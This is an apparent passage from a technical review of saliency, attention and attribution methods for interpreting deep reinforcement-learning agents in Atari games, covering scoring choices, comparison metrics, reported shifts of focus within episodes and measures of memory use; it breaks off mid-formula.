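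Blurry maps can spread saliency from one box into another even when the boxes do not overlap. Beylier and colleagues found that gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps gave the agent's score display more saliency than LRP maps did. They suggest that these methods spread saliency from the agent's paddle onto the display when the paddle is near the top wall.

### Raw scores and shares

A curve can show an object's raw score or its share of the total saliency. The two can move in opposite directions, as these invented scores for a ball and a paddle show:

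| Situation | Ball | Paddle | Total | Ball's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| The ball moves and the map follows it | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Both scores halve | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| The ball's score halves and the paddle's falls to 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 80% |
| The ball gains exactly what the paddle loses | 6.4 | 1.6 | 8 | 80% |

When the scores go from 4 and 4 to 2 and 0.5, the ball's raw score halves while its share rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A plot of shares would suggest that the agent now relies more on the ball, although the output has become less sensitive to both objects. The ball has the same share in the last row, but there its raw score has risen. Shares also completely hide a change in overall sensitivity, as the third row shows.

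The simplest safeguard is to plot the total next to the shares. This is especially important when the total is small. Scores of 0.02 and 0.005 also give the ball a share of 80 per cent, but neither object has much influence then, and noise could easily reverse their order.

Raw scores have a different weakness, which depends on the method. In LRP, the pixels' relevance scores add up to the output, so if an action's score rises from 5 to 10 because a point is likely soon, the total relevance also doubles. Every object's raw score can then double without any object becoming more important to the choice of action. Using each object's share of the total relevance removes this effect.

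An object's share of the saliency also depends on whether the total includes the background. In their own version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of the saliency fell on the background when they used gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation methods. An object with half of the saliency on all objects would then have less than a fifth of the saliency on the whole screen. LRP put more of its relevance on the objects than these methods did.

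### The attention profile

The attention profile, or h-profile, which Beylier and colleagues proposed in November 2025, summarizes an agent's focus with one number per object. Its main use is to compare checkpoints and algorithms. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect 50 inputs, each a stack of four frames, and label which pixels belong to which object. For Atari games, the positions of moving objects come from the console's memory.
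2. For each input, use LRP to pass relevance from the output back to the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons. Keep the smallest set of neurons *S* that holds at least 90 per cent of that layer's relevance.
3. For each neuron *k* in *S*, set its relevance to 1 and that of all other neurons to 0, and pass this back to the pixels. The result is a separate map for each neuron.
4. Add up each map over the pixels of an object, weight the sum by the neuron's own relevance, add the results for all the neurons and average over the inputs.

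For object *o* and the set of inputs *X*, this gives

*h*(*o*) = (1/|*X*|) Σₓ Σₖ *R*ₖ(*x*) · *R*ₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(*x*), where *R*ₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(*x*) = Σₚ *R*ₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(*x*).

The first sum runs over the inputs, the second over the neurons in *S*, and the last over the pixels *p* of the object. *R*ₖ is the relevance of neuron *k*, and *R*ₚ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the score of pixel *p* in that neuron's map.

Suppose the last hidden layer has only three neurons, with relevances of 6, 3.5 and 0.5. The first two account for 95 per cent of the total, so the third is left out. The first neuron's map gives 0.5 to the ball and 0.2 to the paddle, and the second neuron's map gives 0.2 to the ball and 0.6 to the paddle. For this input, the ball scores 6 × 0.5 + 3.5 × 0.2 = 3.7 and the paddle scores 6 × 0.2 + 3.5 × 0.6 = 3.3. The profile is the average of these scores over all 50 inputs.

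The 90 per cent cut-off therefore applies to neurons and does not discard faint pixels. It is meant to save time and reduce noise. Beylier and colleagues tested 3,072 combinations of settings, with cut-offs from 10 to 100 per cent and from 5 to 200 inputs. The number of inputs affected the values, but the overall pattern was consistent even with few inputs.

The published formula does not divide by the total, but the graphs show proportions. Whether one averages or divides first can make a large difference. Suppose the ball has all the relevance in one input, 10 units, and the paddle has all of it in another, 1 unit. Averaging first gives 5 for the ball and 0.5 for the paddle, so the ball's share is 91 per cent. Taking shares first and then averaging gives 50 per cent each. Averaging first lets inputs with large outputs dominate the profile.

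The profile adds up relevance over an object's pixels, which favors large objects. An earlier version, in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), instead averaged each object's relevance over its pixels with non-zero relevance. If a ball has four pixels with 2 units of relevance each and a paddle has 32 pixels with 0.5 units each, the paddle has the higher sum (16 to 8), but the ball has the higher average (2 to 0.5).

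In an experiment with the newer version, Beylier and colleagues doubled the ball's size in their Pong, and the ball received considerably more relevance even in untrained networks. They therefore put more weight on comparisons of the same object between agents or checkpoints, where its size and colour stay the same.

### What the profile leaves out

The profile averages over moments, so it doesn't show how reliance varies within an episode. One agent might rely only on the ball in half the inputs and only on its paddle in the other half. Another might rely on both equally all the time. If their totals are equal, the two agents have identical profiles, although only the first switches between objects.

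The choice of inputs also leaves out some moments of play. Beylier and colleagues use an input only if every object is present, no objects overlap and the input is not a duplicate. In Pong, this excludes frames where the ball is off the screen and frames where its pixels overlap a paddle, which may happen around the time of a hit. In Space Invaders, the labelled objects include shots, so every input must contain one. Agents that had learned not to shoot could not produce any suitable inputs.

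A researcher could skip the average and plot the inner sums frame by frame to get an object time series. However, the admission rules would leave gaps in the series, perhaps at the moments when a shift is most likely, so it would need different rules for missing and overlapping objects.

The profile combines the four stacked frames in each input, so it cannot show whether the ball's current position or its earlier positions mattered. This is one reason other researchers have developed methods that learn a mask over several frames.

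The choice of labels also limits what the profile can show. An agent may rely on the distance between the ball and its paddle or on the ball's speed, but neither has pixels of its own. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their profile can obscure such relations. They also tested how labelling mistakes affect the profile of one agent that parks a simulated remote-control car. Removing a label changed the profile most when there were only a few broad labels, such as "car" and "target", while swapping labels had the larger effect when every geometric part had its own label.

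Finally, a feature can score highly in the profile because it affects the value estimate, even if it has no influence on the agent's next move. In the A2C and PPO agents, the policy and the value estimate share all layers through the last hidden one, so this layer carries information for both. When Beylier and colleagues repeated their measurements with gradients and perturbation, they measured changes in this layer instead of in the action scores.

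### Comparing two maps

Researchers often need one number for how similar two maps are. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared the maps of PPO agents with human gaze in six Atari games. They trained a separate network on eye-tracking data to predict where expert players would look in each frame. They made the agents' maps with the blur formula and divided the scores in each map by their total, so that they added up to 1.

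Their first measure is Pearson's correlation between an agent's map *P* and a human map *Q*:

CC(*P*, *Q*) = cov(*P*, *Q*)/(σ_P σ_Q).

The covariance in the numerator is positive if the same pixels tend to score above average in both maps, and σ is the standard deviation of each map. The result is 1 for maps with the same pattern, around 0 for unrelated maps and −1 for opposite ones. For reference, the network that predicts human gaze had a correlation of only 0.562 with real gaze in frames it had not trained on, but Guo and colleagues say this is high for this kind of task.

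Correlation treats an area that only the agent marks the same way as an area that only the humans look at. Guo and colleagues wanted a second measure that mainly penalizes the agent for missing what humans look at, because people can keep an object in mind without looking at it. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which SARFA applies to action shares:

KL(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *Q*(*i*, *j*) log(ε + *Q*(*i*, *j*)/(ε + *P*(*i*, *j*))).

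The sum runs over all pixels, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pixel adds a lot to the divergence if *Q* is high and *P* is close to zero, but adds nothing if *Q* is zero, whatever the value of *P*.

The same measure can compare two moments of one agent's play, but the result depends heavily on the order of the maps. Suppose the ball, the paddle and the score display have shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 at one moment and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 at the next. With the earlier map as *Q*, the divergence is 0.35, which reflects the drop in the paddle's share. With the later map as *Q*, it is 8.5, nearly all of it because the score display's share rose from zero. This larger value depends on ε, which Guo and colleagues set to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If ε were one millionth, the divergence would be 2.9.

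Neither measure detects a change in overall sensitivity. If every score in a map halves, the new map still has a correlation of 1 with the original, and the divergence between them is 0 once each map is divided by its total.

When different frames are compared pixel by pixel, neither measure can distinguish an object's movement from a switch to another object either. For example, a map might mark only the ball, as a patch of 50 equally bright pixels in a frame of 84 by 84. If the ball moves far enough that the old and new patches don't overlap, the correlation between the two maps is about −0.01, as one would expect if the agent had switched to a different object. Pixel-level measures are therefore best for comparing two maps of the same frame, for example from two checkpoints or from an agent and a person. For different frames, it is better to add up the saliency for each object and then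 compare the objects' scores.

### Fixed frames and the agent's own play

A researcher comparing checkpoints can give them all the same frames, which isolates the effect of the weights. The researcher can instead use frames from each checkpoint's own play, in which case the differences also reflect the situations each checkpoint gets into.

The situations an agent encounters can have a large effect on average saliency. Suppose a network gives the ball 80 per cent of the saliency when the ball is approaching and 20 per cent when it is moving away, and training never changes this. Early in training, the ball is approaching in 30 per cent of frames, so its average share is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 per cent. Later, the agent returns more balls, so the ball is approaching in 60 per cent of frames and its average share rises to 56 per cent, although the network would still produce the same map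 for any frame.

Running both checkpoints on both sets of frames would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the frames. In this example, each checkpoint would give 38 per cent on the early frames and 56 per cent on the later ones. If the weights had caused the change, the two checkpoints would give different results on the same frames.

Guo and colleagues used 100 fixed frames per game, sampled evenly from one game by a trained PPO agent. In their 2024 version, Beylier and colleagues instead used 150 frames from ten episodes of an agent's play. For their newer profile, they sampled three inputs each from ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents and kept 50 of the 60. The set therefore includes both poor and skilled play, but all of it comes from A2C agents, even when the profile describes a DQN agent.

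In Breakout, the game in which a ball knocks out a wall of bricks, the two approaches gave similar overall development and similar final profiles. The main differences were in DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that predicts the distribution of future rewards instead of only their average. Around one million and four million training steps, the amounts of relevance on the ball and the bricks depended on which frames were used. The similarity supports the broad pattern in that game, but a brief rise or fall in the middle of training could still come from the choice of frames.

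Fixed frames are better for showing how training has changed a network, but an agent's own play is the right sample for showing what it focused on during its games at a certain stage.

### Attribution pooled over a data set

Another approach analyzes many frames together, without producing a map for any single moment. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) uses a method of this kind that Jacob Hilton described in 2024. The method looks for a small number of pixel patterns that explain most of the variation in a network's output across a data set. A pattern might be all the pixels that change when a character moves up the screen.

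The method needs two quantities. The first is the covariance matrix *C* of the pixels, which describes how much they vary across the data set and which of them vary together. The second is *G*, the average of ∇*f* ∇*f*ᵀ over the data set, where ∇*f* is the gradient of the output. It describes how sensitive the output is to each pixel and to combinations of pixels. The method then looks for a projection Π, a matrix that reduces each frame to at most *k* patterns, with as small a value as possible of

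Tr[(*I* − Π) *C* (*I* − Π)ᵀ *G*].

*I* is the identity matrix, and *I* − Π extracts the part of a frame that the reduction discards. The trace, Tr, adds the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. The whole expression estimates the average squared change in the output if the network received the reduced frames instead of the originals.

If the features vary independently and do not interact in *G*, each one's importance is its variance times its average squared gradient. Suppose these two values are 9 and 0 for the score digits, 4 and 1 for the ball's position, and 1 and 2 for the paddle's position. The products are 0, 4 and 2, so with *k* = 1 the method keeps the ball's position. Principal component analysis, a standard method that uses only variance, would keep the score digits, even though the output does not depend on them.

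A feature that never changes in the data set has zero variance, so the method gives it no credit, even if the agent would fail without it. The method also averages the variation and the gradients separately, so it does not record when each was large. It can therefore give the same result for an agent that switches between the ball and the paddle as for one that always uses both.

Lintunen and Machado recover a little of this information in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a series of rooms. They divide the stored frames by room and compute separate maps for each. The maps mark keys, doors, skulls, laser gates and parts of the status display. They show how sensitivity differs between rooms, but not how it changes during a visit to a room. The frames come from the agent's store of past play, so comparing two checkpoints would mix changes in the network with changes in the situations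 the agent had encountered.

Lintunen and Machado's maps also explain only one network in the agent, Wayfarer. This network learns which features of the game change slowly, and Wayfarer uses these features to learn skills such as climbing down a ladder. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, one of the network's outputs tracked the two slowest cars. After the researchers added a training goal that favours things the agent can control, the output tracked only the chicken's height on the screen. A different network chooses Wayfarer's actions and processes the image separately, so it may still rely on the cars.

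## What agents focus on at different moments of a game

Nearly all reports of shifts in focus within an episode date from 2015 to 2019, when researchers watched saliency videos and described what they saw. The best-known reports come from Greydanus and colleagues, who studied three A3C agents with LSTM memory, one each for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. Each agent had trained for 40 million frames and scored well above the human baseline. The researchers used the blur method to make a policy map and a value map for every step.

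The researchers describe their sample as "three episodes (2000 frames each)", which could mean three episodes of each game or one of each. At 60 frames a second, 2,000 frames last 33 seconds, or a little over two minutes if they counted only every fourth frame. They then noted the strategies and features that stood out, so their reports show that a pattern occurred but not how often.

### Pong: the paddle, then the ball

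The Pong agent beat the computer more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the ball approached and the agent moved into position for this shot, the saliency map marked almost nothing but the agent's own paddle. After the shot, the saliency centred entirely on the ball. This suggested a different strategy from the one Greydanus and colleagues had inferred from ordinary video, in which the agent first lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

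Greydanus and colleagues attribute the agent's focus on the paddle to the game's determinism. The ball and the opponent always respond the same way, so the agent can make a precise series of moves without checking the ball in each frame. They conclude that the agent has overfitted to this opponent, so its strategy would probably fail against a different one.

A map may leave out the ball because the agent is replaying a fixed sequence, or because it has already worked out where the ball will land and still holds the ball's path in memory. The map alone cannot distinguish these cases. Changing the ball's course in mid-flight would help to tell them apart, because an agent replaying a fixed sequence would miss.

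Greydanus and colleagues say the agent focuses on the ball after the shot because neither paddle can then alter the outcome. This makes good sense for the value estimate but less for the policy, because no action matters at that point. They don't separate the value and policy maps in their description.

### Space Invaders: a target marked twice

In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell from ordinary video whether their agent aimed at individual aliens or sprayed shots at dense clusters. In the saliency video, the policy map marked one alien while the value map still marked one the agent had just destroyed. The agent then shot at the new target, and the value map marked it too. The researchers interpret this sequence as aiming. Both maps also tended to mark the area above the ship, which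 might help the agent tell whether it has cover or a clear shot.

The order fits what each output depends on. Before the shot, the alien's position affects where the ship should move and when it should fire. After the shot, no move can change the bullet's path, but the expected reward still depends on whether the bullet hits.

Greydanus and colleagues did not move the marked alien to see whether the agent would follow it. An experiment on another agent shows why this matters. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) made one of the few claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey that had been tested. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, which worked well against a triangular formation of ships. When they inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships. It seems to have learned a routine that suited the usual formation, although its play could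 easily have been mistaken for aiming.

### Breakout: the tunnel and its test

Good Breakout players dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, so that the ball bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall and quickly destroys many bricks. Greydanus and colleagues found that an agent's value map was almost blank in one frame, but 20 frames later it marked the far left of the wall, and it kept marking it for the next 70 frames. They report that the agent enters and leaves this "tunneling mode" within a single frame, and that the tunnel site stays salient until the tunnel is finished. They had expected possible tunnel sites to become salient early in the game and stay salient.

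The tunnel site appeared in the value map, which is unsurprising because a tunnel is likely to earn many points. Its appearance there does not show that the policy steers the ball towards the tunnel.

Atrey and colleagues tested the broader idea that agents recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. They started from a Breakout frame in which the tunnel was highly salient and changed the game's state in three ways:

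- They moved the bricks sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels as such, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel and kept roughly the same strength. Instead it became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right.
- The paddle was on the right in this frame, which might have explained the difference. They therefore also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency around the tunnel still depended on its location.
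- They mirrored the frame, once with only the bricks reversed and once with the ball and paddle reversed as well. Neither version produced a mirror image of the original saliency around the tunnel.

In the full mirror image, the ball, paddle and tunnel keep the same positions relative to one another, so the tunnel's presence and its relation to the ball and paddle cannot explain the original map. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the saliency depends heavily on where the tunnel is on the screen.

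Atrey and colleagues tested an A2C agent without memory, whereas Greydanus and colleagues had watched an A3C agent with memory. The test undermines the general inference that an agent understands tunnels if a tunnel is bright on its saliency map, but it doesn't refute the original observation, because the agents differed. Atrey and colleagues also measured only saliency, and did not check whether the agent would still send the ball towards a relocated tunnel.

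Both results could have the same explanation: if an agent nearly always digs on the same side, its network may learn only that a gap in that place is valuable. Nikulin and colleagues suspected something similar in 2019, in an observation included in Atrey and colleagues' survey. After one of Nikulin and colleagues' agents with an attention module destroyed several bricks in the upper part of the screen, it began to focus there and continued to do so when the ball was elsewhere. They speculated that the agent had no high-level concept of digging a tunnel and struck wherever it had already managed to strike.

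### Why policy and value maps differ

The driving game Enduro provides a simple example of why two maps of the same frame can differ. The player drives along a road and overtakes other cars. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a variant of DQN whose network splits into two branches after the layers that process the image. One branch estimates the value of the situation, *V*(*s*), and the other estimates the advantage of each action, *A*(*s*, *a*). The network then combines them into an ordinary action score:

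*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) + (*A*(*s*, *a*) − mean of *A*(*s*, *a*′) over all actions *a*′).

Without the subtraction, the network could add 5 to *V* and take 5 off every advantage without changing any score, so the two branches would have no fixed meaning. *V* is the same for every action, so only the advantage branch affects which action has the highest score.

Wang and colleagues made a gradient map for each branch, using |∂*V*/∂*s*| for the value and |∂*A*(*s*, *a*\*)/∂*s*| for the advantage of the best action *a*\*. In the first of the two moments they show, there are no cars in front, and the value map highlights the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map highlights very little, because it hardly matters which way the agent steers. In the second moment, a car is immediately in front, and the advantage map highlights it.

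Some invented numbers show how this comes about. On an empty road, the actions left, straight and right all have a score of 10:

| Situation | Scores for left, straight, right | Value | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Car on the horizon | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Car directly ahead | 9, 4, 9 | 7.3 | 1.7, −3.3, 1.7 |

The distant car lowers every action's score equally, so it affects only the value. The near car makes driving straight much worse than swerving, so it also affects the advantages. As the distant car comes closer, it would begin to appear in the advantage map as well as the value map, where it was already visible.

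Wang and colleagues also report that the state value can be much larger than the differences between action scores. For a standard agent trained on Seaquest, a submarine game, the average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the scores of the best and second-best actions was about 0.04.

A similar split appeared in Ms. Pac-Man, with different agents and a different saliency method. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) tested two agents, an ordinary network without memory and another with an attention module. They let each play for more than 200 frames and then applied the blur method to the last frame. Both agents' policy maps mostly marked the area close to Ms. Pac-Man. The ordinary agent's value map mainly marked the score, while the attention agent's value map marked paths leading further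 through the maze.

### Enduro: from the road to the scoreboard

*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) describes the most varied shifts within a single game. The researchers added a module to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN with separate value and advantage branches. The module divides the processed image into a 7 by 7 grid and learns two sets of importance weights for the cells. The network multiplies each cell's features by these weights before it computes the action scores. For each set, the researchers take the cell with the highest weight and use gradients to find the pixels that affect that weight most. They call the two resulting regions the agent's "gazes".

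In Enduro, the player has to overtake a certain number of cars each day, and overtaking more brings no extra reward. A board at the bottom of the screen counts down the cars that remain. Yang and colleagues report five patterns:

| Moment | First gaze | Second gaze | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal racing | Other cars, near or far | Own car and a short stretch of road ahead | Normal |
| Last 13 cars before the target | The board | Own car and road | No noticeable change |
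| Target reached | The board, now showing flags | The board | The agent stops driving |
| Shortly before dawn | Mountains and sky | Not described | The agent starts driving again |
| Smog | An empty area beside the road | Not described | Slightly worse |

With 13 cars left, the agent's focus shifts without any change in its driving. Yang and colleagues compare this to a runner who celebrates before reaching the finish line. A simpler explanation involves the value branch. The agent can earn at most 13 more points that day, so the number on the board becomes a good predictor of future reward. Because the module serves both branches, the first gaze may have switched to something needed to estimate value but not to choose an action.

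After the agent reaches the target, its focus and its behaviour change together. Yang and colleagues argue that the agent focuses more on the flags than on the road because the flags signal that no more reward is available, and that it stops driving as a result. This is plausible, but they did not test whether removing the flags or showing them early would change the agent's driving.

They write that the agent recognises dawn from the light grey sky and the orange mountains, but they also state that they converted every frame to greyscale. The network could therefore have used the brightness of the mountains, but not their colour.

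The method for selecting a gaze can also make a shift look more abrupt than it is. Some cell always has the highest score, so there are always exactly two gazes, even if the weights are nearly equal. If the weight of a car falls from 0.31 to 0.30 while that of the board rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the gaze jumps from the road to the board although the weights have barely changed. This selection method may also be why the gaze lands on an empty area in smog.

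In Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, one gaze stayed on the player's character while a second moved between targets. In Ms. Pac-Man, the second gaze focused on ghosts, then on a cherry when one appeared, and on the last pellet near the end of a level. When Ms. Pac-Man entered a tunnel, it focused on the exit before anything was visible there. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice blocks to build an igloo, it moved from the next block to the igloo and the bear that guards it. Yang and colleagues illustrate these patterns with selected frames and don't report how many episodes they watched.

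Weaker agents can focus on quite different things. Greydanus and colleagues also examined A3C agents that never reached human level in these three games. Their Enduro agent focused on the distant mountains rather than the car it needed to avoid, perhaps because the mountains helped it steer. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors that Ms. Pac-Man had already cleared instead of her or the ghosts. These agents lost no points when a ghost caught Ms. Pac-Man, which may be why they had not learned to track ghosts.

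### Scanning ahead and trip-wires

The attention agent of Mott and colleagues has an attention module that can search for different things from one moment to the next. At each step it does the following:

1. Layers with their own memory turn the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a short list of numbers for matching, called a key, and a longer list that describes its contents.
2. An LSTM, which chooses the actions, produces four queries from its state at the previous step.
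3. The module multiplies each query *q* by the key *K* of every cell and adds up the products, Σₗ *q*ₗ*K*ᵢⱼₗ. A softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1.
4. For each query, the module adds up the contents of all the cells in proportion to their weights. The LSTM receives the four sums, but has no other access to the image.

The queries depend on the LSTM's memory, so earlier events in the game can change where the agent attends. To test whether this helps, Mott and colleagues trained agents on seven games with queries that stayed the same throughout play. These agents had a median score of 275 per cent of human level, compared with 541 per cent for the full agent. They did worse than the full agent in six games and better in Seaquest, where enemies appear in a regular pattern.

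Each key also contains a code for the cell's position on the screen. A query can therefore match a type of object anywhere on the screen, or whatever is at a certain position. Mott and colleagues call these "what" and "where" queries, and many queries mix the two.

Mott and colleagues report that in games that show a map from above, such as Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the agent's attention scans ahead along corridors that lead away from the player, following possible routes. When a ghost is on one route, the attention switches to a different route or the player takes one. The researchers call this forward planning.

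The blur maps support part of this account, because blurring points along these routes changed the agent's outputs. However, the attention that reached furthest ahead mainly affected the value estimate, so the agent may use the distant parts of a route more to predict its reward than to choose its next move. Mott and colleagues also don't report how often the agent changed direction after scanning a corridor with a ghost in it.

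Trip-wires are places that receive attention until an object crosses them, at which point the agent reacts. Mott and colleagues give three examples:

- In Space Invaders, there is one on each side of the ship. When a bullet crosses one, the ship moves the other way.
- In Breakout, the attention first spreads around the ball and then narrows to a short line on its path. When the ball crosses that line, the paddle moves towards it.
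- In Enduro, one query watches the area just in front of the agent's car.

In Space Invaders and Enduro, these places move with the player, and in Breakout the line's position depends on the ball's path. Blur maps would easily miss a trip-wire in an empty area, but attention weights can mark the area before anything enters it.

Mott and colleagues ran two tests of whether the agent uses the information in the areas these maps mark. In the first, they set all weights below a tenth of the highest weight to zero and let the agent play four games. Its scores remained broadly similar, so it does not seem to depend on information from the faintly marked areas. The test doesn't show that it needs every brightly marked area. The image layers also pass information between neighbouring cells over time, so a marked cell may contain information about an object elsewhere.

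In the second test, the researchers added a fish to the image in Seaquest at a time and place where none had ever appeared in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it, fired and turned away. The fish was only a picture and could not be destroyed, so the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responds to new objects that attract its attention. It does not test the trip-wires, which would require placing a bullet on either side of the line and comparing the agent's reactions.

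### What later studies have repeated

The difference between policy and value maps has the broadest support. Studies found it in a dueling network, in A3C agents and in the agents of Mott and colleagues, using both gradients and blurring. Yang and colleagues and Mott and colleagues built their agents differently, but both found that in Enduro one part of the attention was on the road just ahead of the car and another was on more distant cars.

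Several groups have seen saliency or attention on tunnels in Breakout, but the brick-shifting test weakens the usual explanation. The original videos still appear to be the only evidence for the sequence of paddle and ball in Pong, the target marked twice in Space Invaders, and the trip-wires. Lovering (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented the agent of Mott and colleagues for a reproducibility challenge, but describes the work as mostly a programming exercise and recommends other sources for a modern version. Rebuilding the architecture is not enough to confirm that trip-wires or scanning occur regularly.

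Few of the older claims were backed by experiments. Of the 46 claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues, 36 come from Greydanus, Wang, Yang, Mott, Nikulin and their respective colleagues, and the survey lists no experiment for any of these. Mott and colleagues did run a fish test, but it did not address the specific patterns listed in the survey.

Most newer studies address other questions. Beylier and colleagues criticise the earlier practice of interpreting a few frames from a single agent, but their own profiles don't show how focus changes during an episode either. Two other recent studies compare agents with human players.

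The 2025 study *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* found that an agent playing the road-crossing game Freeway consistently focused on most of the cars and on the chicken, while human players concentrated more on the chicken's own path. By contrast, according to the survey by Atrey and colleagues, Bogdanovic and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a Freeway agent ignored distant cars and focused on the more dangerous ones nearby. The two studies used different agents and methods, so each description may be right for its own agent.

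*CR-Eyes* (2026) presents an agent that models where players look as well as how they play. Over whole episodes, human players mostly looked at the centre of the screen, while the agent looked at the upper left, where the player's character starts. Episode length can explain part of such a difference, because an agent that dies early contributes only opening positions to the average. The researchers therefore cut the human episodes to the average length of the agent's, and systematic differences remained. The whole-episode average also hides individual moments, such as a scene in which the character was in the top left corner while the agent's focus stayed on an empty area in the middle right.

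## Reliance on earlier frames and on memory

An agent can rely on something that is no longer on the screen. A saliency map of the current frame cannot show it, so the map may be blank even when the agent's next move depends on what it saw earlier.

Suppose an agent with a frame stack receives four frames in which a ball is at heights 40, 44, 48 and 52. No single frame contains the ball's speed, but together they show that it moves 4 pixels per frame. If a researcher hides the ball only in the newest frame, the agent could still infer its height of 52 from the other three. The agent could then move exactly as before, so the map of the newest frame would leave the ball out. Hiding the ball only in the oldest frame might change nothing either, since the later frames give the same speed.

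A recurrent network receives only the newest frame, with the ball at 52, and its memory of earlier frames, so the ball's speed has to be encoded in that memory. A blur map shows only which parts of the newest frame the agent uses while its memory is intact. Testing the agent's reliance on memory requires changing the memory itself, or changing earlier frames and running the network through the sequence again.

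### Shrinking the memory by one per cent

At each step, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory vector of the 256-unit LSTM in their A3C agents by 1 per cent and measured how much the policy changed. Shrinking the vector weakens the memory relative to the information from the current image. In Pong and Breakout, the effect peaked immediately before the ball met the paddle. In Space Invaders, the role of memory was less clear.

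The timing fits their saliency video of Pong, in which the map marked the agent's paddle but not the approaching ball. An agent that remembers the ball's path would need that memory just before contact. But Greydanus and colleagues call the result preliminary and suggest that the policy may instead be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Shrinking the information from the current image by 1 per cent at the same steps would help to distinguish these explanations. If the policy's sensitivity to that change peaked at the same moment, the peak would not be specific to memory.

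The test also changes the whole vector at once, so it cannot show whether the important content was the ball's speed, the paddle's last movement or something else. Because the change is very small, the test measures sensitivity to small changes, as a gradient does.

### How far back an agent looks

A newer measure estimates how many steps back the influence on an agent's output reaches. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, compute the gradient of each output with respect to every earlier observation. The weight *w*ₜ of an observation is the average size of its gradients over all later outputs. For a window that ends at step *T*, the temporal range is the weighted average lag:

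ρ = Σ *w*ₜ (*T* − *t*) / Σ *w*ₜ.

The measure was tested on small control and memory tasks. In one of these, Copy-*k*, the agent has to output the observation from exactly *k* steps ago, so the correct lag is known. For agents with a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, the measure gave 12.2 steps when *k* was 10 but 8.4 when *k* was 1, a large overestimate of the short lag. The formula can cause much of this error, because it counts every lag from the end of the window, even if the observation affected an output long before then. For example, an agent that used only the previous observation should get a range of 1, but in a window of 32 steps it would get 31/(1 + ½ + … + 1/31), or about 7.7.

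In a more direct behavioural test, they kept only the last *m* observations at each step, rebuilt the memory from those and let the agent act. The GRU agents got the maximum score on Copy-1 with two observations, which is all the task requires. On Copy-10, a larger agent with a different kind of memory scored 0.98 out of 1 with the last 18 observations and 0.05 with the last 9, which cannot include the answer. The same agent scored only 0.56 when its memory ran without being rebuilt, so older history can also hurt performance.

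### A mask learned over several frames

*Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate network to mark the important pixels in all four frames of an Atari agent's input stack. Its definition of importance adapts a 1969 proposal by the economist Clive Granger that one series of events causes another if the first helps predict the second. In the adapted version, a feature is causal if the agent chooses better actions with it than without it.

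Suppose *a*\* is the best possible action and *v*\* the best achievable value. At step *t*, the agent's error is

εₜ = *L*(*a*\*, *a*) + α |*v*\* − *v*|,

where *a* and *v* are the agent's action and value estimate, *L* is a distance between actions, and α is a small weight. To score a set of features over an episode, they add up how much the error grows when the agent does not have them:

Δε = Σₜ γᵗ (εₜ without the features − εₜ with them).

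The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. If Δε is positive, the set contains at least one causal feature.

Nobody knows the best action in an Atari game at every step, so Shi and colleagues remove it with the triangle inequality. If *a*′ is the agent's action with some features hidden, then

*L*(*a*\*, *a*′) − *L*(*a*\*, *a*) ≤ *L*(*a*′, *a*).

Hiding a set of features cannot increase the error by more than the distance between the agent's actions with and without those features. The same holds for the value estimate. If hiding the set changes neither the action nor the value estimate at any step, Δε for that set cannot be positive, and the features are not causal.

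This makes the test stricter than the definition. Suppose the ideal steering angle is 0 degrees, and the agent normally steers 1 degree to the right but steers 1 degree to the left when a feature is hidden. Its error is the same both times, so the feature is not causal by the definition. But the action has moved by 2 degrees, so the method tries to keep the feature. In practice, the method looks for what the agent's output depends on, which is close to reliance, whether or not this dependence improves the agent's actions.

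The mask network *g* gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the stack *X* multiplied by this mask. Training minimises

Σₜ γᵗ [*L*(π(*X*ₜ ⊙ *g*), π(*X*ₜ)) + α |*v*(*X*ₜ ⊙ *g*) − *v*(*X*ₜ)|] − β Σₜ ‖1 − *g*‖₁.

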